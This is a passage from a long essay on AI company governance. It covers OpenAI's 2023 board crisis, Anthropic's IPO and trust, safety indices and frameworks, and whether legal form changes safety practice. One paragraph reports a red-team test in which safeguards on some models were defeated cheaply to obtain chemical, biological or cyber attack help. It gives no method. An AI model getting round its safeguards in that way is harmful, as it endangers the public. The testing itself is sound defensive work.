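Within three days, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, and a Microsoft executive said publicly that the company would match their pay. They also wrote that the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal.

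The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were preparing to buy stock from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Employees probably could not have sold at that price if the company had fallen apart first.

Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor became chair. The share sale went ahead three months later at a slightly lower valuation. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, and OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Altman was back on the board by March 2024.

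### What the board lacked and what it did badly

OpenAI's directors could legally have stayed in office and kept Altman out, but they might then have been in charge of a company with hardly any staff. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's models, its name and the choice of chief executive, but not the researchers, who could resign, or the computing power, which came from Microsoft.

Microsoft had extensive rights over OpenAI's work under their 2019 partnership, according to Fortune, so it could offer OpenAI's staff a place to continue much the same research. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, its computing supplier and its employees' best alternative employer, which would have been a problem for the directors however good their judgment.

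The board of an ordinary for-profit company can also lose its staff if it dismisses a popular chief executive. But it would usually have the main investors' support before acting, because they would have appointed some of its members. OpenAI's design kept investors out of the decision, which protected the directors from investors' votes but also left them without investors' support.

The directors themselves caused other parts of the failure. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the board had the authority to dismiss Altman. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company. Nonprofit control did not cause these mistakes. A board with the same powers could have found a permanent successor beforehand and explained its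 reasons to the staff on the first day, but OpenAI's directors named two interim chief executives in three days.

It's hard to know whether better preparation would have been enough. Gioino mentions that former directors testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. If the staff had heard that testimony in November 2023, some of them might not have signed the letter, but the share sale would have been just as valuable to them.

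The crisis is also an imperfect test of whether the board could enforce a safety decision. The investigators blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a disagreement about safety, though Gioino cites reports that safety concerns played some part. Employees would have had much less reason to leave if the board had only postponed a model by three months. The board could not replace OpenAI's management against the wishes of its staff and Microsoft, but it might have won a smaller dispute.

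Fried thinks such a crisis could happen again, because the OpenAI Foundation's directors today are no more constrained than those of 2023. He told Gioino that they are "probably not going to do anything crazy" in the near term, since Altman selected the current board. But he thinks companies should design a structure to last for decades, including under directors who get on less well with management.

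### What OpenAI's investors asked for

In 2024 OpenAI began to argue that investors would no longer accept its unusual structure, and the terms of two funding rounds support this. According to press reports, the investors who provided $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. In spring 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, then the largest private funding round on record, but could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

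OpenAI's executives negotiated these terms and wanted the change themselves, so the terms are weak evidence of what investors would have insisted on if the company had resisted.

The terms investors accepted after the attorneys general intervened are a better guide. Investors got the ordinary stock that OpenAI had proposed in December 2024, but the nonprofit stayed in control.

SoftBank completed its investment anyway, and the $122 billion round followed in March 2026. Investors committed that money knowing that a nonprofit would appoint every director. The sum equals up to two thirds of all the money invested in OpenAI over its history, which is more than $180 billion according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026).

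Some of the money may have depended on removing the profit cap, but apparently not on ending the nonprofit's control. The result for the mission is mixed because the cap, which was also a protection, was removed.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was a separate obstacle to raising money. Fortune reports that the companies' October 2025 agreement lifted a fundraising restriction dating from their 2019 partnership. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing. It got a stake worth about $135 billion, access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Some of the difficulty OpenAI attributed to its structure may therefore have come from an ordinary commercial contract.

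### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) is the best evidence that a company can raise very large sums while keeping a mission guardian. In November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

The banks that managed the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the offering's final total to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing stockholders who sold some of their shares. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid a further $26 billion for Class N shares.

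The table's early prices come from Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the last price comes from Zinner.

| | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Expected range before the sale | $70 to $78 | 6% to 16% lower |
| Offer price, November 18 | $83 | |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | 34% higher |
| Midday, November 19 | About $107 | 29% higher |
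| Close, November 20 | $88.91 | 7% higher |

Most of the excitement had faded by the second day, but the shares still closed above their offer price. By comparison, SpaceX, which owns xAI, opened 11% above its offer price in June.

Anthropic warned buyers about its structure on the cover of its filing, calling its governance "novel" and describing the powers of the trust and the founders. Some analysts had expected such a structure to lower the share price. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's status as a PBC "could cause some investors to discount the stock."

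Before the filing, the investment data firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0, but thought the filing could lower it to as little as 5.5 or raise it to as much as 8.5, the widest range for any factor on its scorecard. Its analysts didn't yet know whether the founders would get special voting shares or whether the trust would keep its status. The founders got the shares, the trust kept its status, and the sale set a record.

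This suggests that a company with a mission guardian can still raise very large sums. But the new investors gave up less than it seems. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, they bought roughly 6% of the company. Even with one vote per share and no special classes, they could not have elected a director unless many earlier investors had joined them. Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), and such investors often don't vote.

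The seven companies paid the same $83 for shares without a general vote as the public paid for shares with one. They had agreed with Anthropic to use the public price, so nobody bargained over the value of a vote, and the equal price doesn't show that investors thought the votes were worthless. Some of these buyers also had other reasons to invest. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered to finance some of its payments. Google's purchase of about $10 billion halved the $20 billion in financing that Anthropic could still request from it. On Zinner's account, these deals look more like part of a supply relationship than a judgment about corporate governance.

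### Special voting shares in other listings

People who buy newly listed shares are used to having little control. Nearly half of the technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which usually keeps founders in charge. Among all companies that went public that year, the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to Jay Ritter's data, which Lichtenberg cites.

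Investors have had little reason to regret giving up votes. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The voting structure may not have caused the difference, since the founders of a very promising company can demand special voting shares and the founders of a weaker one may have to do without them.

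These figures make Anthropic's sale a weaker test of its trust. The buyers accepted an unfamiliar arrangement, the trust, on top of a familiar one, founder control. Measuring what the trust cost would require a similar company with the same founders and growth but no trust, and none exists.

### What the share price leaves out

Growth alone could explain why investors overlooked the trust, since a company growing as fast as Anthropic can ask them to accept almost any structure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and describes this as a slowdown.

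Investors may also expect the trust never to do anything expensive. If they see a 1% chance that the trust will one day force a decision that costs Anthropic 20% of its value, they should pay 0.2% less for the stock (1% × 20%), or about 17 cents a share. At a 25% chance, they should pay 5% less, or about $4 a share. Anthropic's share price fell by more than $22 between its first trade and the next day's close, so nobody could detect either discount.

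Analysts disagree about far larger amounts than that. The research firm New Constructs suggested in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of the value the offer price implied.

There is reason to expect that the trust will cost investors little. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Dario Amodei sounded firmer when he rang the opening bell at Nasdaq, promising that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). An investor who shared Mowshowitz's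 reading of the filing could still expect few delays.

Anthropic still needs more money after the listing. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand beforehand, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales after expenses. The total of $248 billion is less than a third of the roughly $800 billion it has promised to spend on computing, so future revenue and fundraising have to cover the rest. If the trust's directors held back an important model for six months, Anthropic would have the same bills and less income, and its employees could watch the effect on their own shares every day. The trust has survived one very large fundraising, but it has not yet had to defend a decision that made raising that much money harder.

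### OpenAI's plans to list

OpenAI may provide the next test. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so regulators can review its plans before the public sees them. The company said a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans are probably easier to carry out as a private company, but Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott thought it had few other sources for the capital it needs (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

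In September Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying it would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were moving too fast. Garfinkle took the safety worries seriously but wondered whether Altman found them easier to discuss than more immediate concerns.

Money may have been one of those concerns. That month OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered its targets to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at the lower valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

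Price and competition are more likely explanations for this than the nonprofit's control. OpenAI had the same structure in March, when investors committed $122 billion, and the lower target is still 47% above the March valuation of $852 billion. Elliott thought ChatGPT was losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic, and Anthropic also has a body meant to protect its mission.

OpenAI's executives may still decide that the structure is the problem, particularly if banks tell them that a simpler company would sell for more. Fried's suggestion that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general for looser terms is therefore worth taking seriously. The obvious term to loosen would be the rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, since stock market investors would probably prefer directors who can also weigh profit.

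OpenAI could not drop that rule quietly, the way xAI dropped its benefit status, because OpenAI made its promises to two states. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, has little reason to be lenient. But Fried also told Gioino that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," and the states have already accepted one restructuring that they might have fought in court.

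### What would settle the matter

Neither side has the example it needs. A convincing one for the defenders would be a decision by a mission guardian that costs the company a lot of money, that managers or investors try to reverse, and that still stands a year later with the guardian in office. The decisions by guardians that come closest all fall short:

| Decision | Costly? | Opposed? | Did it stand? |
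|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's board ends sales in territories Israel controls, 2021 | Yes | Yes, by Unilever | No, Unilever's 2022 settlement let them continue |
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | Yes | Yes, by staff and Microsoft | No, he returned in four days |
| OpenAI's safety committee asks for two model delays, dates unknown | Unknown | No, according to its chair | Apparently |

The safety committee's delays could become good evidence if OpenAI published how long they lasted and what it gave up by waiting. A three-month delay during a race with Google would be much stronger evidence than a two-week delay that nobody minded. Anthropic's trust is not publicly known to have made a decision of this kind, and Fried, who prefers the trust's design to OpenAI's, accepts that it is untested.

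The critics' case would be much stronger if, for example, the states loosened OpenAI's conditions to help it sell shares, or Anthropic's founders used their influence over the seventh board seat to get a disputed model released.

A long period without a dispute would be harder to interpret. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. But if a trust never objects, outsiders can't easily tell whether that's because the managers are careful or because the trust would lose. Ben & Jerry's had gone about 21 years without an open conflict when its board announced the end of those sales.

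## Whether company form changes safety practice

A trust or nonprofit board that oversees a company's mission could make the company more careful in its everyday work even if it never wins a public dispute with executives. Executives who expect its questions might test a model for longer or publish more about its dangers, without outsiders hearing of any disagreement. If so, hybrids should have better safety practices than ordinary companies in the same business.

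On the available measures they do, by a modest margin. It is much harder to show that their legal form is the reason.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Lévesque compares the legal structures of three American developers with their actual practices. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary company, while Anthropic and OpenAI are hybrids. Because OpenAI has changed form, its structures can also be compared over time. Lévesque is particularly interested in how the companies behave as they raise more capital and prepare to go public.

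The report finds that the three companies organize themselves differently but end up behaving alike. Training and running AI systems costs so much that all three have to satisfy investors. In Lévesque's words, "they all ultimately move to the beat of the market," and they settle any conflict between mission and money in favor of money.

In the announcement of the report, Lévesque claims only that structure "alone" is not enough, which leaves open whether it helps. If all three companies sometimes give way to commercial pressure, legal form might make no difference, or it might make the hybrids give way less often. Determining which is true would require some measure of how careful each company is.

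### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt at such a measure is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent out a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains covering 37 indicators, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

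One of the 37 indicators is company structure. Reviewers consider whether a company's legal setup includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, so a hybrid can earn a better grade simply for being a hybrid. The overall scores are therefore slightly circular as evidence of whether legal form changes safety practice.

Company structure belongs to the governance domain, along with three indicators on whistleblowing. The institute gives only letter grades for each domain, but these are enough to work out a narrow range for each company's score without governance. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 means its six domain scores add up to about 15.96. Its B for governance stands for a score between 3.0 and 3.3. Subtracting that and dividing by five gives Anthropic a score without governance of between 2.53 and 2.59.

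| Company | Form | Overall score | Score without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 (C+) | 2.53 to 2.59 |
| OpenAI | PBC with a nonprofit parent | 2.28 (C) | 2.28 to 2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 2.01 (C) | 2.01 to 2.07 |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 1.32 (D+) | 1.24 to 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | 0.88 (D-) | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of an ordinary company | 0.87 (D-) | 0.84 to 0.90 |
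| xAI | Ordinary company since May 2024 | 0.65 (F) | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | 0.47 (F) | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | 0.33 (F) | 0.26 to 0.40 |

Excluding governance leaves the order of the nine companies the same, with the two hybrids on top. The hybrids average about 2.4 and the other seven about 1.0.

That comparison makes the hybrids look better than it should, because the other seven include companies with far less money and three that operate under Chinese rules. Google DeepMind is a fairer match, and OpenAI scores only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher, roughly the difference between a C and a C+. The ordinary companies differ from one another by more than five times as much. Legal form can't explain why Google DeepMind is so much more careful than Mistral, since both are ordinary companies.

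The top companies also got similar grades in individual domains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, which covers the testing they have done on their main models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tied on current harms and on sharing information. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

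The Future of Life Institute's index relies mostly on company disclosures that the institute can't verify, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to look safer than an equally careful one that doesn't. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Readers who disagree with that statement will put less trust in a grade that depends on it.

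A narrower test avoids some of these problems. In July 2026 the AI safety research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

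A supporter of hybrids would have predicted this result, and the testers didn't have to rely on the companies' own claims. But if two of the four models hold up and company form makes no difference, both will come from hybrids one time in six by chance. The result is encouraging for hybrids, but it isn't strong evidence that company form affects safety.

### Anthropic's safety framework

Safety frameworks, the documents that tie a company's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models, give a longer record. Anthropic introduced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures.

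The changes over the next two years were smaller, and some tightened the policy while others loosened it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research and allowed six months between full assessments of its models instead of three. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, because it judged that few employees could carry out such a theft and that it would not add much to the risk.

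Anthropic made a major change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, explain that the old policy set out safeguards for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't meet them. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

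Anthropic argues that it eased its safety restrictions because one careful company can't make AI safe by stopping. If that company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead." The argument is reasonable, though Anthropic admits in its policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen."

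Anthropic replaced the old pause with three promises that depend on its rivals. In the table, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could automate AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
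| Every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it is safe | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it can |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out the case Anthropic's argument is about, a careless competitor close behind, where Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing." It has therefore promised to delay when delay would least hurt its competitive position, because either nobody can overtake it or everyone else is being careful too. That is commercially understandable, but it gives the public the weakest promise when competition is most dangerous.

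Anthropic's move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one drew criticism. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change "massive." Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI laboratories worthless. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a "living document." The company announced the change openly, but a promise offers little lasting protection if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

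Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to ask for an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

If Anthropic concludes that a model is dangerous but wants to go ahead, and a major reason is that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto. It also links legal form to safety practice, since Google has no equivalent body. The link is fragile, though, because the requirement is in Anthropic's policy rather than its charter, and the board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

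Anthropic has kept some of its new promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal that, by January 1, 2027, the company's internal testing would find weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as hundreds of outside testers could. Anthropic met the goal in October 2026. The company judged its own success, and the goal didn't require it to give up any sales, so this is better evidence that Anthropic can do safety work than that it will sacrifice revenue for safety.

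### The other companies' frameworks

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Future of Life Institute calls this the "assist clause" and describes it as a way to avoid a race in the final stages of development.

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its own requirements in response to a careless rival. One reviewer writes that it "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors." Executives can also overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group, although the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could still stop a release.

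Google DeepMind has broadened its framework with sections on AI that manipulates people, AI that pursues the wrong goals, and models used only inside the company. But the index's reviewers found that the company had in effect abandoned its earlier promises to pause, and they couldn't tell who inside Google could halt a release that executives wanted. Meta also weakened its promises to pause.

xAI had less to weaken. It published its first draft in February 2025, nine months after it stopped being a benefit corporation. The framework sets some thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but xAI has no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, and nobody has clear responsibility for making one. The reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding."

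The two hybrids, Anthropic (B-) and OpenAI (C+), still have the best grades for their frameworks, ahead of Google DeepMind (C), Meta (C-) and xAI (D). But companies of both kinds retreated from the promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous, and for similar reasons. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. One reviewer thought "all the developers" had the same flaw in their frameworks, since none has to apply its rules strictly if its competitors don't.

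### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

Anthropic took a similar position with its investors, according to Mowshowitz, who reads its October 2026 filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Anthropic also describes "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, as the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A board that cared only about stockholders could have approved both statements.

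On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic on its own paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN).

Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he argues that developers must "slow down enough to navigate it safely." He proposes a law to limit how fast AI can improve itself, and presents Anthropic's own actions as first steps toward following such a law voluntarily. Anthropic had already invited outside evaluators to work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

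The pause is consistent with the filing, because a company can stop releasing models while it continues to develop them. The pause could still be expensive if customers move to OpenAI or Google in the meantime. If it lasts long enough to cost Anthropic money, it also counts against Lévesque's broadest claim, that AI companies settle every conflict in favor of money.

It is harder to say how much Anthropic's form contributed to the pause. The founders' special voting share prevents impatient investors from replacing Amodei, and his directors can defend the pause as serving the public benefit in the charter. At an ordinary company with one vote per share, he would have had to worry more about being replaced and about whether his directors could defend the decision. But Mark Zuckerberg has nearly the same freedom from investors at Meta and hasn't used it this way, so Amodei's beliefs seem to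 explain the pause at least as much as his legal position does.

### The Pentagon dispute

A dispute with the US military allows a more direct comparison of two public benefit corporations. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and it lost the contract. OpenAI negotiated its own safety terms and reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

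Ofer Eldar of Berkeley's law school and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School think the companies' structures help explain the difference. In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), they divide companies with a social mission into two types. A "socially oriented" company carries out the mission through its business, while an "income-generating" company makes money and passes some of it to a charity, as the brewer Carlsberg does.

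They put Anthropic in the first group. Its trust gets no income from the company, so nobody can defend a troubling contract by saying it will fund charitable work. They think OpenAI moved into the second group in 2025, when it removed the caps on profit and its Foundation committed to large charitable spending. A Pentagon contract can now bring in revenue and, indirectly, money for curing diseases, which gives OpenAI's directors a respectable reason to approve it.

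Company form could plausibly influence a decision this way without anyone breaking a rule. But this seems to conflict with OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts in safety and security decisions. If autonomous weapons are a safety issue, the revenue shouldn't have mattered at all. In that respect OpenAI's rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which lets directors consider revenue.

Eldar and Ørberg also don't show that anyone made the decision for the reason they give. That would require evidence that OpenAI's directors discussed the Foundation's income, or that Anthropic's trust insisted on the refusal. The two chief executives may simply have disagreed about what the Pentagon could be trusted with.

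An ordinary company can also turn down military work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. Employee pressure may therefore influence such decisions as much as a charter does.

Anthropic's company form did not keep it out of military work either. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, it once prohibited military uses of its models and later reversed that policy. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes reports connecting Anthropic's technology to a missile attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 girls. Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision.

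The dispute with the Pentagon shows that Anthropic would give up money to defend two limits. Those limits still allowed uses that many people would consider contrary to a mission of benefiting humanity. xAI, which supplies the military "without ideological constraints," appears to have no such limits, and the index's reviewers gave Anthropic some credit for having them.

### Did the founders make the difference?

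All these comparisons are limited because AI companies were not assigned legal forms at random. Founders who worry about AI are more likely to choose a protective form and to pay for careful testing, so their companies would look safer even if the form had no effect.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company whose concern for safety came before its legal structure. Morley and colleagues, who helped design its trust, say the company wanted to commit itself to safety and looked for a structure that would let it do so while earning profits for investors.

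An ideal test would compare companies with different forms whose founders held the same beliefs. The closest comparison is between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose founders also worried about advanced AI but failed to get a more independent structure from Google. Anthropic scores about half a point higher when the governance grades are excluded, and its safeguards held in FAR.AI's test while Google's failed. One might not expect these differences if founders' beliefs were all that mattered.

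The comparison between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is some evidence that form matters, and probably the best there is, but the two companies differ in many other ways. Google has to fit AI into products that billions of people use, and its executives, rather than DeepMind's founders, make many of the decisions about how to do so. Anthropic also attracts employees who care about safety, partly because of its reputation. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, so that those companies will copy them. If this has worked, Anthropic has improved its rivals' safety too, and comparing it with them understates what it has achieved.

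The comparison between company forms is weaker still because the index includes only two hybrids, and they have different owners, guardians and rules. If Anthropic's founders had set up an ordinary company and it had behaved the same way, an ordinary company would have had the best score.

### Companies that changed form

When a company changes its legal form but keeps the same leader, founders' beliefs are less likely to explain a change in its safety practice. xAI is the simplest example, since Elon Musk controlled it before and after it gave up benefit status in May 2024. It got a D in the institute's winter 2025 index and an F in summer 2026, when, for the first time, it also didn't answer the survey.

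The timing doesn't support this explanation, however. The decline came about two years after xAI stopped being a benefit corporation, and the institute published its first index only in December 2024, so xAI has no grade from before the change. SpaceX's acquisition of xAI in February 2026 is a more recent possible cause. xAI also had no published safety framework while it was a benefit corporation, so there is no evidence that having or losing that status affected how careful it was.

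OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C after it became a PBC in October 2025, but the drop means very little. Its score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute had added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, since the previous edition. The expert panel also had a new member.

OpenAI's framework is better evidence, because the company added the clause about competitors' behavior in April 2025, when the nonprofit still managed the whole business and profits were still capped. That arrangement was the strongest legal protection OpenAI has had since taking on investors, and it didn't stop the company from loosening its commitment.

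In February 2026, Anthropic's trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic weakened its safety policy by dropping its promise to pause. Under the current policy, the company must consult the trust about such changes but doesn't need its agreement. The trustees may have found the argument about competitors convincing, objected and lost, or accepted the change in return for the new rights over outside reviews that they got two months later. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and the possibilities have very different implications for how useful the trust is.

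Google DeepMind also abandoned its promises to pause, although its legal form did not change. The companies moved in the same direction even though their forms diverged, which suggests that competition mattered more than legal form.

### What outsiders would need to see

A safety framework shows what a company has promised, and a test of its models shows what it finally released. Neither shows what happened in between, when somebody had to decide whether a worrying result was worth a delay. The most useful records would be:

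- the minutes and votes of boards and safety committees before each major release
- the dates on which staff found a danger, told the directors and released the model
- the contracts and releases a company turned down, with its own estimate of the lost revenue
- any request by a trustee or nonprofit director, and what the company did about it

More evidence on whether company form changes safety practice may emerge. The trial of Musk's lawsuit produced testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had asked for two delays. Anthropic has promised to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it follows its policy, but the check will cover procedures and "not substantive outcomes." The public could learn more from Anthropic's outside evaluators if the company lets them publish what they see.

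Testing whether company form changes safety practice would require records from conventional companies as well as hybrids. If Google's executives had delayed their models as often and for as long as Anthropic's executives, Anthropic's trust would look much less important. Evidence that the trust's directors had outvoted executives who wanted to release a dangerous model would make it look far more important.
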